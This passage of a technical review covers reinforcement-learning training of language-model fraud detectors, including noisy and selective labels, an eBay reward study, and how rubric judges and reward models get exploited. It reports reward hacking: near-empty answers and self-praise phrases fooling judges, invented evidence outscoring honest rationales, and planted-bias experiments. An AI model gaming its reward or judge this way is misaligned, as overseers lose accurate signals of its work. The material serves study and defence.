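Fraud detection has only two verdicts, so nearly every wrong label is active, and the figures for active noise are the better guide. Even those may be too optimistic, because a wrong fraud label is always the opposite of the truth, whereas wrong answers to different mathematics problems have little in common.

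*From Exploration to Exploitation* (2025) reports more tolerance of wrong labels. On a task that involves finding items on a computer screen, accuracy was 45.0% before training. It rose to 55.0% after training with clean labels, 53.6% with half of them wrong and 47.0% with all of them wrong. But a wrong label in this task marks one of many possible places on the screen, and the model would rarely pick that exact place. Much of the noise therefore probably had no effect on training, so the result is weak evidence that fraud detection would tolerate wrong labels as well.

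#### Can a formula correct the noise?

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections for rewards with known error rates. One subtracts from the reward the rate at which wrong answers earn it, then divides the result by $J$. GRPO's standardisation would cancel this shift and rescaling, just as it cancels a class weight, so the paper inserts the corrected value after that step.

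Their other correction needs only the share $\rho$ of right answers that fail to earn the reward. A rewarded response gets the coefficient $\rho$ and an unrewarded one gets $\rho-1$. If $\rho=0.2$, these are +0.2 and −0.8. The average coefficient for right answers is then zero (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0), while training makes wrong answers less likely.

In one test, wrong mathematics answers earned the reward 20% of the time, and right answers failed to earn it 5% or 45% of the time, depending on their format. Without correction, the model's average score fell from 20.3 to 17.6, although Rad and colleagues' analysis would predict only slower learning, because $J$ was positive for both formats (0.75 and 0.35). With the two corrections, the score rose to 31.2 and 31.9 respectively. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) also reports gains from correcting for estimated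 error rates, of up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

Zhu and Kang got less encouraging results with the second of Cai and colleagues' corrections. It brought no consistent improvement on a data set with half its answers wrong, even when they gave it the true error rates. It also failed on the natural database errors, probably because the formulas assume stable error rates, while these errors depended on the question. Errors in fraud labels also vary by case, since reports are far more likely to be missing for some scams than for others.

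To correct wrong labels, Yang and colleagues replace a label with the model's most common answer once that answer has become steadily more frequent. This raised the average score from 35.5 to 41.9 when half the labels were wrong and active. Their supporting proof assumes that the model starts out preferring the right answer to the wrong label, which is plausible in mathematics, where the answer follows from the question. But the untrained models in Lin and colleagues' study flagged honest orders almost as often as fraudulent ones, so using a fraud detector's most common answer could easily replace a correct label with a wrong one.

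A rising reward would not reveal the mistake either. Zhu and Kang found that a model earned 149% more reward when the labels were its own earlier errors than when they were correct. The model was already likely to give those answers, and training made them more likely.

### The selective-labels problem

A blocked payment has no label. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied the same difficulty in bail decisions and called it the selective-labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses their example, in which the court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other cases in medical testing, lending, financial auditing and content moderation.

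GRPO learns by trying different responses to a recorded case, but a missing fraud label can only come from a decision on live payments. If the bank blocked a payment, the detector can answer "legitimate" eight times in training, and the bank will still not know whether the customer would have disputed it.

Training on approved payments alone is simplest, but it limits the data to payments the previous system rated safest. Labelling every blocked payment as fraud is no better, because the detector then learns to copy the previous system, including its false alarms.

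A common statistical remedy for missing labels gives extra weight to approved cases that resemble the blocked ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that such corrections often fail, even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. For example, if a bank blocks every payment that comes through an anonymous network, there are no approved payments of that kind to weight.

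#### How blocking shapes the next detector

The problem grows when a bank retrains its detector on only the payments that the detector approved. Suppose 600 of 1,000 gift-card payments in January are fraudulent, and the detector learns from them to block most gift-card payments. In February, it blocks 950 of 1,000 and approves the 50 that look safest, two of which turn out to be fraudulent. If the bank trains a new detector only on February's labels, just 4% of the gift-card payments in its training data will be fraudulent. The new detector might then approve most gift-card payments in March, and the fraud would return. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* also warns that wrong risk decisions can feed back and make later decisions less accurate.

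A loop can also make a mistake permanent. If most of the 950 blocked payments were honest, no complaint or chargeback would reveal the mistake. Keeping January's data in the training set would prevent the first error but not this one.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical example of a model with one parameter. At every allowed value of the parameter, the model accepts the same group of people, all of whom have good outcomes. Retraining on those outcomes alone always pushes the parameter to its largest allowed value, because the data contain no bad outcomes to push it down. Collecting more data from the same group would not change the result.

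#### Finding out what would have happened

Differences between decision-makers can reveal some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how Lakkaraju and colleagues, and later Kleinberg and colleagues, used the nearly random assignment of bail cases to strict and lenient judges. If a bank assigns doubtful payments to its reviewers at random, the lenient reviewers will approve some that the strict ones would have blocked. The bank then gets labels for borderline payments, but not for those that every reviewer blocks.

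For payments that everyone blocks, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using experts' agreement to fill in the missing label. In the simulations in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), combining outcomes with consistent expert decisions outperformed the alternatives except in one case designed to show how the method can fail. The danger in fraud detection is that reviewers follow the same written policy, so they may agree because they share a mistake.

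A bank can also ask a suspicious customer for verification before deciding whether to block a transaction. *Doing good by fighting fraud* reports a three-month trial in which an app asked customers to verify their payment method for 12,474 suspicious transactions. It let 7,612 through, and only 12 of these (0.16%) led to chargebacks. If the app had blocked every suspicious transaction, nobody would have found out that nearly all of these were fine. The 0.16% is the share of approved transactions that led to chargebacks, although the study calls it a false negative rate. The share of fraud missed would also depend on how many of the 4,862 blocked transactions were fraudulent, which is unknown.

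The most direct method is for the bank to approve a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise block. This costs money, but the sample represents all the payments it was drawn from.

### A reward for blocked payments at eBay

Qu and colleagues try to learn from blocked payments without releasing any. An open language model wrote a reward with one branch for the 2.06 million approved payments in their February 2026 training data and another for the 3.91 million blocked ones. This reward trains the same kind of small network as eBay's earlier precision-based reward.

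In the branch for approved payments, the reward is 2 for catching a fraud, −2 for missing one and −3 for a false alarm, each multiplied by the payment's dollar weight. The code then limits the result to between −2 and 2. If that weight is the amount in dollars, nearly every payment reaches the limit. As with one of Mixtral's reward functions, the size of the payment then barely matters, and a false alarm is penalized no more than a missed fraud.

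For blocked payments, the reward code uses a risk score from 0 to 1 produced by eBay's newest fraud classifier. The code sets a threshold for each type of buyer, from 0.45 for guests without an account to 0.80 for unknown buyers. Blocking earns more reward the further the score is above the threshold, and approving earns more the further it is below. The code also penalizes clear mistakes in either direction.

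At the first of two checkpoints, the code multiplies this reward by 1.8 and adds 0.5 for blocking. The bonus lowers the effective thresholds considerably. For example, the threshold for an established buyer is 0.70, so a payment that scores 0.60 should pass, but blocking it earns 0.5 and approving it earns only 1.8 × 0.10 = 0.18. Counting only the first checkpoint, blocking earns more than approving at any score above about 0.47.

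Qu and colleagues gave the language model 14 signals to choose from, including scores from the older classifiers that had contributed to the original blocks, and suggested comparing old and new scores. The final code uses only one new score and the type of buyer. According to a comment in the code, the older scores would add noise from out-of-date models. An advantage of writing a reward as code is that a reader can see which evidence it uses and work out the effect of the bonus.

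#### Results over four months

Qu and colleagues chose the best reward using March payments and tested it on payments from April to July. The table shows precision weighted by dollars. The "Labelled only" network was trained on approved payments with a reward from the same search procedure.

| Recall | Existing eBay score | Labelled only | Two branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47.1% | 50.4% | 55.2% |
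| 85% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 29.9% | 33.0% | 35.9% |

The two-branch network has the highest precision in every row. On average, its precision is 6.8 percentage points higher than the existing score's and 3.4 points higher than the labelled-only network's. The labelled-only network is the fairer comparison because both networks receive the newest classifier scores, while the existing score comes from an older model.

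The monthly results are less clear. This table shows the two-branch network's lead over the labelled-only network, in percentage points:

| Recall | April | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +2.8 | +1.0 | +1.9 | +4.8 |
| 85% | +2.8 | −5.3 | −1.2 | +5.0 |
| 90% | −2.1 | −1.4 | −7.2 | +3.8 |

The two-branch network falls behind in May and June at 85% recall, and in April, May and June at 90%, but leads in the other seven of the twelve comparisons. It beats the existing score in every case except July at 80% recall.

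At 90% recall, the two-branch network trails by an average of 1.7 points across the four months but leads by 3.0 when the months are combined. The combined test uses one set of thresholds for all four months, while the monthly tests use a new set each month. The network's scores may therefore be more consistent over time, which would be useful in practice. The combined result may also give more weight to July, when more or larger payments could have helped the network.

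July is also the month with the least reliable labels. Qu and colleagues recorded chargebacks up to 1 September, so customers had only 32 to 62 days to dispute a July payment, compared with at least 124 days for an April payment. Some apparent false alarms in July may be frauds that nobody had yet reported.

Qu and colleagues relate the reversals to the timing of the blocks. Of the fraud each network caught in the combined test at 90% recall, the labelled-only network stopped only 12.5% at the first checkpoint, before the request for the card issuer to authorise the payment, while the two-branch network stopped 64.8% there. eBay wants early blocks, so the lower precision in some months may be acceptable.

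#### Does the network just copy the score?

The score that determines the reward for blocked payments is also one of the network's inputs. On about 65% of its training data, the network can earn a high reward by comparing that input with a threshold, without learning anything about fraud. The paper's reference for the reward code lists the newest scores as inputs too, but its limitations section doesn't mention that the network could copy them.

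Copying the newest classifier could still improve the results if that classifier is good, because rewarding agreement with it may stop the network from learning accidental patterns in the smaller set of approved payments. Comparing the network with the newest score alone, using the best threshold at each checkpoint, would show whether the network improves on that score. The published comparisons use the older score and the labelled-only network, so they don't show this.

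Qu and colleagues state that the true label of a blocked payment cannot be observed, and they caution against treating the second branch's rewards as true labels. They also warn that the method can pass on the old system's bias if that system blocked payments because of information the newest classifier does not receive.

The test has the same gap, because measuring precision requires labels and only payments that eBay approved have them. The results are reasonable evidence that the second branch helped on those payments, at least at 80% recall. They don't show that the network makes better decisions on the kinds of payments that eBay used to block, which was the original problem.

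### When can a score replace a label?

A score is a poor substitute for a label that is only late. A team can instead train on older payments whose chargebacks have had time to arrive, and use reviewers' decisions for the newest fraud patterns. A score is more useful for blocked payments, because their labels will never arrive.

Even then, the classifier must detect the right crime, whether stolen cards or scams. It must also work on blocked payments, where it may fail even if it is accurate on approved ones, because it learned from few payments like them. If a bank released one in a thousand blocked payments from a set as large as Qu and colleagues', it would learn the outcomes of about 3,900. If roughly 70% of the released payments with scores near 0.7 turned out to be fraudulent, and other scores were similarly accurate, the bank would have good reason to use the score for the payments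 it kept blocked.

The reward should also preserve the score's uncertainty. If the reward is $p$ for answering "fraud" and $1-p$ for "legitimate", where $p$ is the score, GRPO pushes the detector towards "fraud" as strongly at a score of 0.51 as at 0.99. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the push is proportional to $2p-1$, so a score of 0.51 has almost no effect.

A language-model detector that reads only text can't copy the classifier's score from its input, but it can still learn to imitate the classifier. This may be worthwhile if the bank wants the classifier's judgement with a written rationale. To correct the classifier's errors, the bank needs real outcomes, which the released payments can provide. It can train on some of these payments and test on others. A learned score is defensible as a reward if the resulting detector does better on the released test payments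 than both the score itself and a detector trained only on approved payments.

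## What does a written rubric add, and how is it gamed?

A rubric can score a model's rationale, which an accuracy reward does not measure even when every label is correct. The closest evidence on whether scoring the rationale improves a detector comes from content moderation, where reviewers apply a written policy to reach a yes-or-no decision on each case, much as fraud analysts do.

### Content moderation at Meta

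At Meta, Liu and colleagues trained language models on three moderation tasks. The model reads a policy, some content, and facts about the account, such as its name and number of followers. It reasons through the policy step by step, then answers true or false. Like fraud teams, moderation teams have few labels, because trained reviewers produce only a few hundred a week, and no program that can check the reasoning the way a compiler checks code.

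When the reward depended on the final answer, the reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. This drop was steeper than in either of the fraud studies that mainly rewarded the verdict. Many responses gave an almost empty explanation and then the answer.

Measured factual errors also fell, but Liu and colleagues attribute this largely to the shorter text. Suppose each factual statement has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. A rationale with ten statements then has about a 40% chance of containing an error, and one with two statements has about a 10% chance, although each statement is just as likely to be false. Counting errors per statement as well as per rationale would help show how much of the drop comes from shorter text.

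Models that went straight into RL drifted from their instructions, while those that had supervised fine-tuning first kept a sensible structure but made more factual errors, producing plausible rationales to fit the label.

To prevent this, Liu and colleagues combined four rewards with equal weights:

$$R=\tfrac14 R_{\text{acc}}+\tfrac14 R_{\text{fmt}}+\tfrac14 R_{\text{len}}+\tfrac14 R_{\text{rub}}$$

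The first two reward the right answer and the right format. $R_{\text{len}}$ rewards reasoning whose length falls within a target range. $R_{\text{rub}}$ is a rubric score for the reasoning, from a judge or human annotations. In a profile-matching task, for example, the judge decides whether the reasoning compares the two profile pictures correctly. The table shows results on one task, with confidence intervals for F1 in brackets.

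| Model | Reward | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Accuracy and format | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) |
| | With length | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) |
| | With length and rubric | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Accuracy and format | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| | With length | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| | With length and rubric | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

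Adding the rubric raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.61 for one model and from 0.54 to 0.60 for the other. Longer reasoning alone can't explain these gains, since the comparison already includes the length reward. But the intervals overlap, and if they are 95% intervals from independent samples, the first gain could be from about −0.03 to +0.27 and the second from about −0.08 to +0.20. Precision rose for both models, which makes a real benefit more likely.

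Other choices had larger effects. In a separate experiment on the same task, Qwen3 8B reached an F1 of 0.87, so the test data or the training settings must have differed. Increasing samples per update from 128 to 1,024 raised recall at 90% precision on that task from 0.18 to 0.81. A fraud team comparing rewards should therefore hold such settings fixed and repeat each run.

#### Small weights can have large effects

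Liu and colleagues found that training on the 61 cases where the untrained model gave different verdicts across repeated attempts worked as well as training on all 677 (an F1 of 0.88 against 0.87). A rubric can make the other cases useful too, because rationales can earn different scores even when the verdicts agree.

In those cases, however, the rubric alone determines the advantages. Suppose all eight verdicts are right, seven rationales score 0.8 and one scores 0.7. The 0.7 rationale gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as a single wrong verdict would get alongside seven right ones, even though the rubric's weight is only one quarter. If all eight verdicts are wrong, training reinforces the wrong answer with the highest-scoring rationale.

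With equal weights, a right verdict with a worthless rationale can also score the same as a wrong verdict with a perfect rationale. Each earns 0.75 if both have the right format and length.

Liu and colleagues noticed that the accuracy reward levelled off early while the rubric score kept rising, and they took this as a sign that the model was learning more about the task. That may be true, but a model learning to exploit the judge would produce the same curves.

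### A flawed rubric for card orders

Suppose a payment company writes this rubric for its detector's rationales:

1. The rationale names at least three risk signals (weight 3).
2. It explains how the evidence supports the verdict (2).
3. It considers an innocent explanation (1).
4. It is clear and well organised (1).

One invented training case is a fraudulent order for headphones. Within the past hour, the same device placed two other orders, which the merchant cancelled. Each of the three orders used a different card. The email address is four years old, which is weak evidence that the order is legitimate.

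The detector writes two rationales, both with the verdict "fraud". The first, which is honest, names the cancelled orders and the different cards, and notes the age of the email address in the customer's favour. It names only two risk signals, so it scores 4/7, or 0.57. The second names the same two signals and adds that the email address is one day old and that the parcel is going to a freight forwarder. The order record shows that the address is older and doesn't mention a freight forwarder. The second rationale considers no innocent explanation, but it meets the other three criteria and scores 6/7, or 0.86.

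Both rationales would receive the same accuracy reward, so the rubric score determines which one training reinforces, and the one with invented evidence scores higher. The problem is worse for legitimate orders, because many contain no real risk signals. The first criterion then rewards the detector for inventing three reasons for suspicion, which may also push it towards false alarms.

When a rubric is used to reward fraud detection, the judge may misapply the criteria, or the rubric may leave out something important, such as whether the evidence is true.

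### When the judge credits too much

Mahmoud and colleagues, at Scale AI, measured both failures during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions. In each field, they used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in one run and GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger judge in another. An outside panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but its scores did not affect training.

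To measure the first failure, they looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. Let $N=1$ if the judge credits a criterion now but did not do so 25 training steps earlier, and let $J=1$ if all three panel members reject that credit. With $w$ as the criterion's weight, the exploitation rate is

$$E=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

where the sums cover every criterion for every test question. A rate of 0.4 means that two fifths of the newly earned credit is undeserved in the view of the whole panel.

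| | Weak judge, start to end of training | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

The rate could rise partly because a model runs out of real improvements, so the only new credits are the judge's random mistakes. But quality also fell on a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, where the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

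Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 undeserved credits into three groups. The right-hand column applies each to the card-order rubric.

| Judge's mistake | Share | Fraud example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Credits "at least three risk signals" when the rationale names two |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Credits an innocent explanation because the tone is cautious |
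| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | Accepts "this order looks unusual" as a risk signal |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same. Rubric writers can therefore prepare for these mistakes without knowing which judge will apply the rubric. The obvious first step is to split compound criteria into separate ones.

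Running the panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no outside judge. They sample responses from the trained model with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those responses are under the same model without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In each run, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. It can help a team decide when to stop training, but it can't show that the rubric's criteria are wrong.

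#### Empty answers and self-praise

A judge can make much cruder errors. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed into responses of fewer than 30 tokens, such as the single word "Solution". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was supposed to compare each response with a reference answer, but it kept marking these responses as correct.

They then tested ten meaningless responses on a range of judges. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave credit for "Thought process:" 67% of the time, GPT-4o 29%, o1 3.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.5%. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave credit for the ten responses 51% of the time on average, compared with 9% for the 7-billion version, so a larger judge was not always safer. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several judgements, did not reliably help.

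The team then retrained the judges on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 model-written solutions that had been cut down to their first sentence and labelled as wrong answers. The retrained judges almost never accepted the ten responses, although the larger one still accepted some of them about 5% of the time on one of the five test sets. The smaller judge agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers.

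In fraud detection, a program can compare the verdict with the label, so an empty answer can't earn the accuracy reward. The judge that scores the rationale can still be fooled. Zhao and colleagues also found that hiding the question from the judge made it much harder to fool, but a fraud judge has to see the question because it needs the order record to check the evidence.

Later work on rubrics found a subtler version of this exploit, in which the model praises its own answer. *AdvancedIF* (2025), on training models to follow instructions, reports that responses began to include sentences such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. A better-trained judge helped. The researchers also gave every rubric two extra criteria telling the judge to look for such tricks, and report that this solved the problem in their experiments.

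*OPD Before RL* (2026) shows how much credit such claims can earn. The researchers searched for phrases that claim correctness or compliance with the rubric, and had a judge regrade the 3,082 responses they found. The judge was told to give no credit for the claims themselves and to provide a quotation for each content criterion it marked as met. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, and checking the quotations lowered it to 0.40. The responses were chosen for suspicious wording, so the average over all responses would fall by less. A fraud judge could follow the same instructions, but it should also quote the order record, because a quotation from the rationale proves only that the detector wrote the claim.

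#### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases or when a model begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a test environment, CHERRL, in which they add a known bias to the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

$R_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score, $b$ is 1 if the response has a chosen irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The features were certain words, a certain layout, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each bias on two tasks, instruction following and health questions. Hacking began when the total reward diverged from the clean reward and the feature became common among high-scoring responses.

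Six of the eight runs led to hacking. The model did not exploit the bias towards blessings in instruction following or the bias towards a layout in health questions. The other runs differed greatly in timing:

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
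| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio is the odds of finding the feature in a good response divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one, measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. In both tasks, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher. This is probably because training on real quality also makes features that go with it more common, which gives the model more chances to earn the bonus. For example, if accurate fraud rationales already tend to contain long lists of signals, a detector would probably learn early to exploit a judge's bias toward long lists.

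The damage also appeared on an independent test of health questions, where training with the clean reward raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. All these results come from one small model, and the "clean" judge may have biases of its own.

Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent that searches saved responses and scores for hacking and is not given the bias they planted. It compares early and late responses, generates a hypothesis about the trick and counts how often the trick occurs. The best version detected hacking in all six runs and was off from the reference step by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed hacking in three runs. This is a reason for fraud teams to keep rationales from throughout training and read early and late ones side by side.

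### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues compared models before and after training and found that a rubric can miss a lot, even with the strong judge. On medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model 85.8% of the time when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original 78.4% of the time when judging without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

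The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Less than 9% was on criteria that require the judge to check whether a claim is true or whether the response avoids a fault. During training, the share of the first kind that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with a better-balanced rubric to see whether the damage disappeared.

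The stronger judge reduced this failure less than it reduced the first. It gave about one seventh as many undeserved credits. The loss of overall quality, judged without the rubric, shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, so more than 40% of the loss in medicine remained. This comparison may overstate how much the stronger judge helped with omissions, because the losses under the weak judge also include the harm from its undeserved credits.

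Each training setup had only one run, and the language models on the panel may share blind spots. Still, the card-order rubric has the same imbalance. All four of its criteria check that something is present. The criterion "names at least three risk signals" doesn't specify whether the signals must be real, so even a perfect judge could give full marks to a rationale with two true signals and one invented one.

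### Three kinds of repair

#### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find a rubric's loopholes before a model can learn to exploit them. In their system, RubricArmor, a language model writes a response that should pass every criterion but contains a deliberate fault. The attack succeeds if the ordinary judge gives the response full marks and a separate quality judge confirms that the fault is present and serious. Another model then rewrites the rubric. The system accepts the new version only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewing model finds the valid criteria still intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

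Accuracy at picking the better of two responses averaged 77.1% over nine test sets with the repaired rubrics, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. The average fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out a bad response, and to 72.8% when it wrote passing responses without deliberate faults. The number of criteria barely grew, so the gain came from better criteria.

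When the team used the rubrics to train three small models, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though some leads were tiny. Its length-corrected win rate was 24.3% on the smallest model, against 22.8% for the strongest alternative, and 42.4% against 42.2% on Qwen3-4B. The paper describes its evidence on reward hacking as indirect, because it shows that the gains remain after correcting for length and style but does not track a stronger judge's score during training. The quality judge can also be wrong, and the "repair" may then penalise good responses. For fraud, an analyst could replace that judge on a sample of attacks.

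#### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric as written but ignores a random 30–50% of its criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. A trick that satisfies only one criterion therefore earns a reward only some of the time. All rollouts on a case are scored on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

They graded responses with GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, and with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much and was not used in training. In the medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model.

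| | Best score in the run | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, no dropout | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical, 50% dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, no dropout | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, 50% dropout | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given 67.5, ten points more than the late average with dropout. In these runs, periodic checks with a stronger judge would therefore have helped more than dropout, which mainly limits the loss from stopping too late. These results come from one run per condition. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the rollouts, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

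Randomly dropping criteria is less effective when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria reward the same thing and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together solves this and gave better results.

The card-order rubric shows the limits of dropout. It has four criteria, so dropout could remove only one at a time. Self-praise that sways the judge on every criterion would still raise the score, and dropout can't add the check for truth that the rubric lacks. If a rubric includes the verdict as a criterion, dropout would sometimes remove it, so a program should score the verdict separately.

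#### Charging for unsupported claims

A more direct fix is to penalize false evidence, but the effect depends on the formula. One option is to reward the harmonic mean of precision (here, the share of claims that have support) and coverage (the share of required content that the response includes). If precision rises from 0.5 to 1, the reward rises by 0.27 when coverage is 0.8, but by only 0.05 when coverage is 0.2. A response that misses most of the required content therefore gains little by removing its unsupported claims.

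*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a paper on training customer-support agents, describes this weakness. The researchers replaced the harmonic mean with a reward dominated by precision and left the other main parts unchanged. The share of answers with unsupported statements fell from 17.2% to 12.3%, so the problem was reduced but not eliminated. The result is encouraging for fraud detection because fraud detectors, like support agents, have to stick to the records in front of them.

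Penalising the proportion of false claims creates a different loophole, which *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes for a medical model. If two of eight claims are false, the error rate is 25%. Adding twelve true but trivial claims reduces it to 10% without correcting anything. *Baichuan-M3* therefore weights claims by how much they add. For a fraud rationale, a simpler fix is to subtract a fixed amount for each false claim, so that padding can't dilute the penalty.

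*Defake-o3* (2026) applies a similar idea to detecting AI-generated images, where the model must give a verdict and point to evidence in the picture. Weak evidence gets a fixed penalty and good evidence gets only a limited reward, so listing many doubtful signs doesn't help the model. When the model calls a real image fake, its evidence is also likely to fail the check, which adds to the penalty for a false alarm.

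Some designs also reduce credit for faults elsewhere in the response. *MetaRubric* (2026) credits a criterion only when the response covers it and has evidence for it, and caps the total score if the response makes unsupported claims elsewhere. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, a confirmed serious fault cancels the credit for the answer and for every positive criterion. Cancelling everything is risky when the judge makes mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, a rationale with five true claims has a 14% chance of losing all its credit. The judge in *V-Rubrics* is given the response and the criterion but not the image, so it can catch an invented detail only if the criterion contains the relevant fact.

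### The card-order rubric, repaired

The repaired version splits the checking between a program and a judge. The detector must list each piece of evidence with the name of a field in the order record, the field's value and what that value suggests. A program checks that the field exists and holds that value. A judge with access to the whole record then decides whether the value supports the interpretation. Both checks are necessary because a detector can copy a number correctly and still misread it, as Lin and colleagues' 14B model did with the age of an email address.

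The requirement for three signals disappears. Instead, analysts list the facts that matter in each training case, whether they suggest fraud or innocence, and the detector earns credit for the share it finds. An order with one important fact needs only one item. The reward is

$$R = 2a + a\,\frac{h}{m} - \min\!\Big(1,\frac{u}{2}\Big)$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, $m$ is the number of important facts, $h$ is how many of them the rationale reports correctly, and $u$ is the number of unsupported claims. True facts that are not on the list neither gain nor lose credit.

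In the headphone order, $m$ is 3: the cancelled orders, the different cards and the old email address. The table compares the two rubrics, assuming the original judge accepts trivial facts as risk signals.

| Response | Original rubric score | Repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Fraud", with all three facts | 0.57 | 3.00 |
| "Fraud", with two facts and trivial padding | 0.86 | 2.67 |
| "Fraud", with no rationale | 0 | 2.00 |
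| "Fraud", with two facts and two inventions | 0.86 | 1.67 |
| "Legitimate", with all three facts | 0.57 | 0 |

The honest rationale now scores highest, and the one with two invented facts scores lower than no rationale at all. A right verdict always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so good writing can't make up for a wrong answer. If every verdict in a group is wrong, the detector gets no credit for covering the facts, but it still loses reward for inventing facts.

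With GRPO, the team should skip dividing by the standard deviation so that the 0.33 gap between the first two rows stays small.

Listing the important facts is the most time-consuming part. At five minutes per order, analysts would need about 400 hours to write lists for a training set as large as Lin and colleagues'. A language model could draft the lists for analysts to correct, or the team could use the lists on a sample of orders and apply only the penalty for unsupported claims to the rest. The lists could also discourage the detector from finding patterns that analysts don't know about, so the rubric doesn't penalize true facts that aren't listed.

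Vague language is still a loophole. The program can't check a sentence such as "the overall pattern is typical of organised fraud" because it names no field, and a lenient judge may not count it as a claim. The safest rule is to show the judge every sentence outside the evidence list and count a sentence as unsupported if it adds a fact or an accusation that the listed items don't establish. Nobody has yet trained a fraud detector on this rubric. A team that wanted to try could start with RubricArmor's method, in which a language model writes rationales that earn full marks despite a serious fault, and analysts confirm the fault before anyone changes the rules.

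## How is a learned reward model gamed?

A learned reward model uses millions or billions of fitted parameters to score a response to a case. An analyst can't find its flaws by reading it, as they could with a rubric that rewards invented evidence, so its errors often come to light only after a detector has trained against them.

### From fitting error to over-optimisation

A reward model learns from a limited set of examples, so it scores some responses too high and others too low. These errors may roughly cancel across ordinary responses, but reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those the reward model overrates. The harder training pushes towards high scores, the more common overrated responses become. Training also changes what the fraud detector writes, so the reward model has to score responses unlike those it learned from, as *Wasserstein Distributionally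 Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

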